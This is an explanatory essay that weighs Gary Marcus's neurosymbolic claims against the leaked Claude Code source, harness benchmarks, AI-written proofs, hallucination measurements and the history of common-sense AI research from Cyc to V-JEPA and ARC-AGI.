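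Within days, Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, called the code a "massive vindication". At its centre he found a "kernel", print.ts, with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested IF-THEN conditions, which he thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. He concluded: "Claude Code isn’t better because of scaling. It’s better because it is neurosymbolic." Less than two years earlier, Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, had predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", but Claude Code still depends on a large language model for every line it writes.

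Marcus made two claims about Claude Code, one about what it contains and one about why it works well. Reading the leaked source code can settle the first claim but not the second, because the leak did not include the model's weights, the learned numbers that scaling is supposed to improve.

### How a coding agent works

A language model produces only text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory, checks and a control loop. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, followed one request through the leaked source: "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts." A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose this one expects a login to last an hour, but the code ends it after 60 seconds. The repair would go roughly like this:

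1. The harness assembles the request, the project's instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model replies with a request in a fixed format to use a tool, in this case to run the test.
3. The harness parses the request and compares it with its permission rules. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it, and by default the harness asks the user about anything the rules do not cover.
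4. The harness runs the test and adds the output, "expected 3600, received 60", to the conversation.
5. The model receives the longer conversation and asks to read the file that sets the time limit, then to change the 60 to 3600, then to run the test again. Each request goes through steps 3 and 4.
6. The test passes, the model replies without requesting a tool, and the loop ends.

The loop is simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, a 2026 study of a research prototype, includes a complete version in 18 lines of code. Most of Claude Code's half a million lines handle permissions, long conversations, plug-ins, saved sessions and errors.

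The loop, the parser, the permission rules, the interpreter and the test are all symbolic, since each follows explicit instructions. The model chooses the next step, writes the new code and decides when the job is finished. The harness also has a few neural parts, including an optional classifier that checks whether an action is safe. Liu and colleagues cite an outside estimate that only 1.6% of the codebase is "AI decision logic". This figure does not strongly support Marcus, because it counts lines of source code, which do not include the network that found the faulty time limit.

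Agents also differ in what controls the loop. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) contrasts three arrangements: in Aider, the user chooses the files; in Agentless, a fixed program calls the model at set points; and in a larger group of agents, the model selects the tools. Claude Code belongs to the larger group. Its model "acts completely through tool calling", according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026).

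This reverses the arrangement in AlphaGo, where the symbolic search controlled the process and ruled out illegal moves. A coding agent's model can write any program, and testing will catch a mistake only if someone has written a test that covers it.

### What print.ts does

Marcus picked the wrong file. print.ts is named after the `--print` option, which Anthropic documents as the way to run Claude Code non-interactively, for example from a script. *Inside Claude Code*, an unsigned guide to the source, describes the file as a dispatcher that sorts incoming messages by type, such as requests to interrupt the current turn, switch models or end the session. A programmer who opens Claude Code in a terminal in the usual way reaches the agent loop without going through print.ts.

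The loop is in a different file, query.ts. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) calls that file the heart of the system, and *Inside Claude Code* and Liu and colleagues agree. Every way of using the program, including print mode, ends up running the code in that file.

Marcus's figures match those in *The Snake That Ate Itself*, an article he had linked to, which presents them as evidence of bad engineering. The 3,167 lines are a single function within print.ts. A programmer quoted in the article says it handles rate limits, Amazon logins, plug-in loading and interruptions, among other things, and should be eight to ten separate modules. Marcus agreed that the symbolic code was "a mess". But any large program with many options has conditions like these, and few people would call an airline's booking system classical AI because it has many IF statements.

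The error doesn't refute his broader point, since query.ts and the tools it calls are symbolic too. But correcting it removes the most impressive part of the story and leaves a plain loop, some permission rules, and the interpreters and test programs that human programmers were already using.

### Two definitions applied to one agent

Whether this makes Claude Code a hybrid depends on the definition. Belle and Marcus use a broad one, covering any framework that combines or supports neural networks with reasoning mechanisms. They admit in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts "in just the same way" as a SAT solver, and then "gloss over the point".

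A SAT solver takes a set of logical conditions and either finds a way to satisfy them all or proves that there is none. Given "Ann or Bob must attend", "Ann and Carl cannot both attend" and "Carl must attend", it works out that Bob attends and Ann does not. The model only has to state the conditions correctly. A Python interpreter has no built-in method for solving such a puzzle and runs whatever method the model wrote, even if it is wrong. The model therefore does more of the reasoning when it uses Python, unless it uses Python to call a SAT solver.

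Mättas, Järv and Tammet give a stricter definition in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026. They require an explicit symbolic representation, such as a program, a query or a proof, and an operator that executes it, checks it or otherwise takes part in training or inference. They treat ordinary tool use and document retrieval as "adjacent context". A tool call qualifies only if the model produces typed or executable output, meaning output in a formal language with defined rules, and an explicit operator then runs or checks that output.

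For the login repair, the two definitions give these results:

| What the agent does | Belle and Marcus | Mättas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in words before acting | No | No, unless an operator can check the steps |
| Reads a file or searches the web | Doubtful, since no reasoning mechanism is involved | Adjacent only |
| Writes a program and runs it | Yes, with the footnote's reservation | Yes, an interpreter executes the output |
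| Runs a test and revises the code | Yes | Yes, a repair loop |
| Compares a command with permission rules | Yes, on a generous reading | Yes, a constraint on what the system may do |

Claude Code meets both definitions. A chatbot that looks things up on the web and summarises what it finds would not meet the stricter one, from Mättas and colleagues. The difference between the two systems is small, though, because a request to read a file is also in a fixed format that a program parses and executes. Someone who wanted to call every agent neurosymbolic could do so on that basis.

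The most common complaint about Marcus's victory rests on that possibility. In an online discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that if access to Python is a win for his paradigm, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. A friendlier reader of his Claude Code essay made a related point, recalling that OpenAI had used simple string matching to screen GPT-3's text. If GPT-3 with a word filter and Claude Code are both hybrids, being a hybrid cannot explain why only one of them can repair software. Such a broad definition also predicts very little, since almost any AI product has ordinary software around it.

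Marcus can fairly answer that his opponents rejected even this much. Scientific American quotes Rich Sutton saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and reports LeCun's view that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Marcus has also said that he does not regard the companies' use of harnesses as a failure on their part. Deep learning is now one tool among several, as he asked in 2018.

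But the kind of symbolic element matters, because Sutton objects to building human knowledge of a subject into a system by hand. A command line contains no theory of logins or software bugs, so Sutton could accept it without changing his position. Of the four parts of Marcus's 2020 programme, only the hybrid architecture has arrived, as Marcus himself says.

### Is the harness what makes the agent good?

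Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, offers some support for Marcus's explanation in *Components of A Coding Agent*. He writes that in many applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model, and that this helps explain why Claude Code can seem far more capable than the same model in a plain chat window. Several experiments have also found large differences between harnesses. One put the same model in five harnesses and got scores up to 27.4 percentage points apart. Part of that gap came from how well the experimenters had connected each harness to the test, since one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

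Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a more careful comparison. They tested seven models in Claude Code and two other harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and its instructions are about a twentieth as long as Claude Code's.

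Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, averaged over the four models that attempted the larger set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Changing the model made far more difference, as a small Qwen model solved only 10 or 11 of the same 45 in Claude Code.

The choice of harness did matter for some models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with another Qwen model, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply exceeded the length limit. With one DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. But no harness was best overall, and most of Claude Code's elaborate features did not measurably increase the number of faults repaired.

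All three harnesses let the model run code, so the main comparison is between a large hybrid and a small one, and it doesn't test how the models would do without symbolic tools. Liu and Han came closer to testing this in a side experiment, where they removed the shell that Claude Code normally uses to run tests. Claude Opus 5's score stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. With so few tasks, a real loss of several points could go unnoticed, but the result is still some evidence against the view that running code is what makes the agent good.

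The history of code interpreters suggests the same thing. In 2023, Marcus and Davis found that models used these tools badly. By 2026 models used them well, and the models had changed much more than Python had. Scaling alone may not explain the improvement, because developers can also train a model by running the code it writes and rewarding it when the code passes tests. If the models improved this way, a symbolic check contributed during training, and its effect is now inside the network.

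### Proofs without a checker

Mathematics is a cleaner test of whether hybrids were necessary. Belle and Marcus argue that logical reasoning requires a solver "distinct from the LLM machinery". In 2024 the evidence supported them, since the best AI results on Olympiad problems came from two hybrids, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker, within the four and a half hours that contestants have for each of the two papers. The Olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

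The newer systems were faster than the previous year's hybrids and outscored them without using a separate solver. This refutes the claim that a system needs such a solver while it is reasoning. The results do not prove that a network can reach this level with no symbolic help at any stage, because neither company published enough about its training to rule out that symbolic programs had graded the practice problems. The results also cover only six problems, and people had to read every proof to find out which ones were right.

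### What the checker added in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers were in use again. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of four numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are quick ways to compute the determinant of larger tables, but the theorem establishes that there is no comparably quick way to compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a proof checker, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

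Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

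A checker can help find a proof, as it does in AlphaProof's search, or it can verify a finished argument that someone has translated into Lean. The completed Lean version looks the same either way, so a certificate for VP ≠ VNP or the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture does not establish that symbolic checking helped with the discovery.

The order is clearer for a result that Anthropic posted on 2 December. It is a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a long-standing question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. By that account, the checkers served to certify the result.

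Certification is still very valuable because it lets people rely on a proof without relying on the machine that wrote it, and the critics had complained that people trusted unreliable machines. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about, since a checker will certify a correct proof of the wrong statement. Marcus promised a different benefit, arguing that networks would reason badly without symbolic machinery. Mathematical results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that networks can reason very well without it, and that it is most useful for checking whether their reasoning is correct.

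### Hybrid and neural robots compared

The best evidence for Marcus's original argument comes from robotics. In a 2026 paper from Tufts University, Timothy Duggan and three colleagues compared a hybrid with two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The hybrid used networks to recognize patterns and a symbolic planner to work out the moves.

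Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the better of the two neural models. With four blocks, a number none of the systems had been trained on, the hybrid still succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. Marcus also reports that the hybrid used almost a hundred times less energy.

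This is the same kind of failure as in the odd-and-even experiment, and the hybrid largely avoids it. But the puzzle suits a planner unusually well. A short, well-known procedure solves it for any number of pieces, so the symbolic part was very unlikely to fail. The neural models may also have collapsed partly because four blocks take at least fifteen moves, while three take at least seven. If every move carried the same independent risk of failure, a robot that completes seven moves 34% of the time would complete fifteen only about 10% of the time, even if it had generalised perfectly. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each occasion requires.

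Other comparisons also favor hybrids, but by smaller margins. In *NS-VLA* (2026), a hybrid that splits a long task into named steps completed 57.9% of a set of long tasks once it had got past the first step, against 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of neural policy. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) found that fairly small models beat larger purely neural ones at simulated household tasks when a symbolic search restricted them to actions possible at the time. For example, a robot would not have to learn from experience that it must open the fridge before it can take out the milk.

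The energy savings outside the puzzle are useful but far smaller than a factor of a hundred. *SkipVLA* (2026) added a classical planner to two neural models that controlled a real robot, and the planner took over some of the steps in three pick-and-place tasks. In successful trials, this cut the energy used by the robot's onboard computer by an average of 52.4% with one model and 29.1% with the other.

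Planners do well in all these studies because, as with Go and geometry, people can write down the rules in advance. The designers know which actions a robot can take and what each one requires.

### Where there is nothing to check against

A harness can correct a language model only when something in it can detect the error. A failing test exposes a wrong time limit, and Lean rejects an invalid proof step. But if a user asks when a minor treaty was signed and the model makes up a date, an interpreter won't detect the error. The model could look the date up, but it first has to treat its answer as doubtful.

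The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this situation. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 times.

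Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate does not mean that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

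These figures partly support the critics. Two of the strongest models, from companies whose agents can repair software and prove theorems, guess at least half the time when they don't have the right answer. But the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that guessing is not a fixed property of large language models. Developers seem able to reduce it greatly without the store of symbolic knowledge that Marcus thought a trustworthy system would need.

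## Building common sense into machines

Much of the knowledge that Marcus wanted machines to have is what he and Davis called common sense, the facts about objects, space, time, causes and people that adults take for granted. They gave InfoQ two examples in 2019. A robot serving drinks at a party should not need instructions to avoid giving a guest a broken wine glass, and a program that reads "Paul emailed George and he answered immediately" should identify George as the person who answered.

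### Marcus and Davis's proposal

Marcus and Davis admitted that getting common sense into programs had proved very difficult. They thought a solution would need four components:

1. Programs start with some knowledge built in. This certainly includes the basic properties of time, space and causality, and probably something about physical objects and people.
2. Programs handle concepts explicitly and reason about the relations between them.
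3. Programs have one body of general knowledge to call on in every task, instead of learning each task in isolation.
4. A learning mechanism adds to that knowledge bit by bit, as the program observes the world and interacts with it.

The robot waiter would start with the idea that one event can cause another. It would have separate concepts for "glass", "broken", "sharp" and "injury", so it could work out that a broken glass has sharp edges and that sharp edges cut people. The same facts would help it sweep a floor or load a dishwasher. Over time it might learn that a cracked plastic cup is less dangerous. A network trained only on serving drinks would need training examples of broken glasses, and what it learned from them might not carry over to a chipped plate.

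Few people in the field dispute that machines need common sense. The claim that programmers must build in its foundations, because a machine will not get them from data, is much more controversial. Blunders like the pig in the writing pen support only the first claim. They show that a program lacked some knowledge, but that knowledge could have come from a programmer or from more data.

### What Marcus wanted built in

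Marcus had explained what "built in" might mean a year earlier, in his paper on AlphaZero. Marcus described the thinking of any person, animal or machine as a function of four variables:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. "Innate" means present before any learning. Nobody can put numbers into this formula, but it helps to distinguish the competing views. On the blank-slate view, *r* and *k* are zero, *a* is tiny (perhaps one rule for adjusting connections) and everything else comes from experience.

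A completely blank slate is impossible, as Marcus pointed out. The "No Free Lunch" theorem establishes that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so a program that generalises at all must favour some patterns over others. The dispute is about how much to build in, and what. In a debate at New York University in October 2017, Marcus proposed ten candidates:

- representations of objects
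- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between types and tokens, such as "cup" and "this cup"
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way to represent affordances, meaning what someone can do with an object
- spatiotemporal contiguity, roughly the fact that things do not jump from place to place
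- causality
- translational invariance, the fact that a thing is still the same thing in a different position
- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits

He later noticed that he had left out time, which heads the list in the 2019 proposal.

About half of these came from Marcus's own work on rules and variables. The rest came from Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist who studies what infants understand at birth or soon after, which she calls core knowledge. Spelke told Marcus that experiments pointed to at least six systems, which deal with objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings and how they engage with each other, approximate number, the geometry of getting around, and the geometry of recognising things by shape. She doubted there were many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to work out which one a situation called for.

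Marcus's opponent in the debate was Yann LeCun. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed him on the ten items, LeCun answered that none of them needed to be innate in an AI system.

LeCun's answer is hard to reconcile with his most famous work. Convolution builds translational invariance, the ninth item on the list, into a network. Marcus quoted a 1989 paper in which LeCun wrote that generalisation improves as more knowledge is built in.

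But Marcus's evidence has a gap too, because most of it concerns animals. Newborn chicks can tell the movement of a living thing from other movement, and human fetuses late in pregnancy respond differently to face-like patterns and inverted ones. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which could die if it had to learn about falling by trial and error. A program can learn from a million simulated falls and from what people have written about cliffs. Marcus accepted that the question of innate knowledge was still open for machines. He called his positive argument the weaker half of the paper, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across a wide range of problems.

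### Mitchell's more cautious request

Mitchell also thought that machines lacked common sense, but she did not offer a design. In her 2018 essay, she wrote that researchers had been trying for decades to give AI systems intuitive common sense, with little progress. She wanted the field to study how people form abstract concepts and make analogies, and to take "a step backward" from ever bigger networks and data collections.

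Mitchell's workshop report lists core knowledge first among the ingredients of understanding. It says that humans and other animals seem to be born with, "or develop very early on", much of this knowledge. Her careful wording leaves open how much of it is innate. If infants are born with the idea of an object, that is a reason to consider building it into machines, but if they learn it in their first few months, a machine might learn it too. The workshop left this question to neuroscience and psychology.

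Mitchell later did some of the research she had asked for. In 2023 she and two colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles grouped by the concept they depend on, such as "inside" or "above". A program that has grasped a concept should solve all the puzzles in its group. People did far better than the machines of the time. When her group repeated the test in 2025, some models matched people's accuracy on a text version of the puzzles. But the researchers also asked for the rules behind the answers, which revealed a difference that the accuracy scores didn't show. The models' rules often relied on superficial features of the grids, and captured the intended concept much less often than people's rules did.

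### Cyc

The longest attempt to give a machine common sense began in 1984, when the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc at a research consortium in Texas. His staff wrote down everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as that people eat only while awake, that they remember only the past, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such facts out, and telling them to an adult would be confusing or insulting.

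A program called an inference engine then works out what follows from the stored facts. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows why this needs a precise notation. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not share one mother. Logic distinguishes the two by the order of its terms: there is one *x* who is king of every Swede *y*, whereas for every Swede *y* there is some *x* who is *y*'s mother. An inference engine runs far too slowly if its language can express everything that English can, so most symbolic systems use a less expressive one. Lenat and Marcus write that the Cyc project found ways to avoid this trade-off.

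In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. By 2017 it had about 24 million rules and had taken around 2,000 person-years. The company Cycorp had taken over the project at the end of 1994, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Cyc had found customers, but it never reached the point Lenat had predicted, where it would know enough to learn the rest by reading.

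In an obituary of Cyc, Yuxi Liu puts the project's total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. He adds that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram was kinder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that at least showed the limits of relying on logic alone, though he had never managed to use it.

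Cyc is strong evidence against writing common sense down one rule at a time, but weaker evidence against Marcus and Davis's proposal for a small innate core and a mechanism that learns the rest. Cyc had millions of rules and no such mechanism. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a replacement for language models, but wrote that what Lenat had tried to do "still must be done". He and Lenat had just proposed combining language models, for fluency, with a system like Cyc, for reasoning that people can check line by line.

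### ATOMIC and COMET

In February 2018 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen promised the Allen Institute for AI $125 million over three years for all its work, including a new common-sense programme called Project Alexandria. Researchers at the institute and the University of Washington, led by Yejin Choi, paid crowd workers to write down the usual causes and effects of everyday events. For "X pays Y a compliment", a worker might write that X wanted to be nice, that Y feels flattered and that Y will probably return the compliment. The resulting collection, ATOMIC, had about 877,000 such entries, written in ordinary language rather than formal logic like Cyc's.

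To build COMET (2019), researchers took a language model already trained on general text and trained it further on ATOMIC, so that it could produce entries for events no worker had described. Human judges accepted about 77% of its first answers. COMET learned from handwritten entries and generated the missing ones, whereas Cyc looked up handwritten knowledge and reasoned with it.

By 2021 the group hardly needed crowd workers to write entries. GPT-3, a much larger language model, wrote new ones, and a second network removed the bad ones. The resulting collection was larger than ATOMIC, more varied and, once filtered, more accurate. The filter was still trained on human judgments, but GPT-3 had already learned from text much of the common sense that the project had been paying people to write down.

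### DARPA's artificial infant

The US military's research agency, DARPA, came closer to testing Marcus's idea. Its Machine Common Sense programme began in October 2018, a month after the agency promised more than $2 billion for AI research of all kinds. Some teams built systems that learned common-sense knowledge by reading. Others tried to build a program with the common sense of an 18-month-old child, starting with Spelke's subjects (objects, agents and places).

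DARPA-funded psychologists and computer scientists at New York University wrote a test for these programs, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, that they could also give to infants. In one of its animations, a shape repeatedly moves to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. The researchers reported in 2023 that eleven-month-olds expected the shape to go to the same object as before, and looked longer if it returned to the old location. They also reported that neural networks trained on thousands of similar animations had failed to learn this expectation.

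A team that included researchers at MIT did much better than the networks with a program that assumed from the start that agents have goals and prefer efficient routes to them. The program scored almost perfectly on most of the tasks. This is some of the best evidence for innate structure, since the networks had plenty of data but lacked that assumption. However, the comparison covers only a world of simple shapes, where the assumption is true by design. The DARPA work did not produce a program with the all-round common sense of a toddler.

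### The "Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019, five months after DARPA's announcement, Rich Sutton argued that this whole line of research was a mistake. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), is the standard statement of the case against built-in knowledge. It claims that over 70 years, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and eventually a simpler method that used far more computation overtook their programs.

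The essay gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton argues that these methods succeeded because computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning can use all that is available.

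He says programmers should not build in space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because their complexity is endless. This list is close to Spelke's. He would build in only general methods that let a program discover such things.

Sutton's examples still have some structure built in, so they do not support leaving everything out. He notes that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about space. Search is also built in, and it belongs to *a* in Marcus's formula. Sutton accepts substantial innate algorithms but objects to innate knowledge of particular subjects, so he disagrees with Marcus mainly about *r* and *k*.

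MuZero, which DeepMind described later in 2019, is a good test of that quarrel. AlphaZero's programmers had given it the rules of each game, which it used to look ahead. MuZero had to look ahead without them, using three functions that it learned from play:

1. It converts the current board or screen into a list of numbers.
2. For each move it considers, it predicts the list of numbers that would follow, and any reward.
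3. From each list, it estimates which moves are promising and how well the game is going.

MuZero searched using these predicted lists, so it could plan several moves ahead without being given the rules for how the pieces moved. The game software still supplied the legal moves for the position on the board and identified the winner. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

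Marcus wrote in 2018 that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a game and relied on programmers to supply them. He also thought DeepMind would probably need more innate machinery to handle board games and Atari games with one system. MuZero handled both with less game knowledge than AlphaZero had. But it kept the tree search, so the result supports Sutton's view of *k* and is only weak evidence against Marcus's view of *a*. Both could have predicted that a program with built-in search and learned rules would do well. MuZero also learned each game from scratch over millions of games, and that way of learning would not help a waiter faced with a single broken glass.

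### Machines pass the Winograd test

The sentence about Paul and George illustrates a problem that Davis spent years on. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. The best known begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too", and ends with either "large" or "small". The word "it" refers to the trophy if the last word is "large" and to the suitcase if the last word is "small". Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose doctoral thesis contained an early example.

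The sentence pairs were meant to defeat shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearer noun" is right half the time. To do better, a program seemed to need knowledge about trophies, suitcases and what fits inside what. Davis wrote most of the original collection at three schemas an hour.

For years, programs did little better than chance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only competition, held in 2016, where the best of six entries scored 58%. Most of the others used hand-built knowledge, but their designers had put in only what the published examples required, and the programs did no better than chance on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018.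 In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5%, and in November another reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. The successful models had learned from large amounts of text and then from practice problems, without any hand-written facts about everyday objects.

The test had flaws, so this is a less clear win for learning over built-in knowledge than it looks. A program could solve 37 of the 273 sentences by simple association. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. "Repaired" goes with roofs in any large collection of text, so a program can choose the right answer without reasoning about the damage. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that lenient scoring, clues of this kind and knowledge leaking in from the training text had all inflated the results. When they corrected for these, the scores of the models they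 tested fell considerably.

Kocijan and colleagues, including Marcus and Davis, concluded that it had been a mistake to assume that resolving the pronouns required common sense. A model that resolves "it" correctly in the trophy sentence may still be unable to use the same fact to pack a suitcase. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that clever engineers would beat the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The concern therefore predated the machines' success, though the timing of the conclusion could make it look as if the critics had changed their standard after the machines passed.

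The mistake also weakens an argument the critics often made, that failures on tests like this one were signs that machines lacked common sense. If a machine can pass without common sense, a low score may also reflect a lack of practice with the format, so the test is poor evidence of whether a machine has common sense.

Harder tests followed, including WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems that crowd workers wrote and a program filtered to remove those solvable by association. The best model scored 79% in 2019, compared with 94% for people, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the problems flawed because untrained writers find it hard to produce good schemas. Winoground requires a model to match captions such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" to the right pictures. Other tests require an explanation,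 and models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right reason for it.

Language models were still erratic outside such tests. Lenat and Marcus report that in 2023 ChatGPT first answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. A person who knew that Romeo commits suicide would also know that he dies. The example supports the claim that machines need common sense, but it does not show whether people have to build it in. Later models became much more reliable without a hand-built store of facts.

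### Learning physics from video

Text is an indirect source of knowledge about falling glasses. LeCun's group at Meta tested whether a network could learn core knowledge of objects from video instead. Their program, V-JEPA, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. It predicts an abstract summary of what is hidden, so it does not have to predict details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

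The researchers tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test infants. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen lifts. V-JEPA passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. In results from February 2025, it chose correctly 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, but only between 60% and 70% of the time on two others. A version trained on one week of video still did better than chance. The researchers concluded that intuitive physics does not have to be hard-wired.

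V-JEPA 2 followed in June 2025, trained on more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no training data from. At about the same time, Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more varied and realistic scenes. People scored almost perfectly, but most of the leading models, including V-JEPA 2, scored at or near chance.

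Video generators had similar trouble. In another 2025 study, researchers filmed real events, such as collisions and pouring liquids, and had several generators continue the footage. The continuations followed the laws of physics poorly, and the generators with the most realistic images were not the ones that got the physics right. Viewers who judge a generator by how its videos look will therefore overestimate how well it models the physical world.

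The video results show that object permanence, the textbook case of core knowledge, can emerge from prediction with very little built in beyond the order of the frames and the position of each patch of the picture. This counts against LeCun's critics. However, the object permanence that emerged in 2025 was fragile and broke down when the scenes changed. This supports the critics, because Marcus and Davis wanted innate structure to prevent that kind of failure.

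### ARC-AGI and a program without neural networks

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built core knowledge into a test instead of a machine. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles, first published in 2019, shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. A rule might be to move the largest shape to the edge. The rules use only concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and sameness. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules in advance, and each puzzle has far too few examples for ordinary deep learning.

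In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tried the second version of the test with AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. If every output is a mirror image of its input, the instruction "flip the grid" is much shorter than a list of every square's colour, so AlexNot prefers it. Trying all possible programs would take too long, so AlexNot keeps and modifies the promising ones, and hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge suggest where to look.

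AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger consider this comparable to the top three contest entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the price, although the contest used a private set of puzzles. They also combined AlexNot with the neural network that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53%, more than either alone. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

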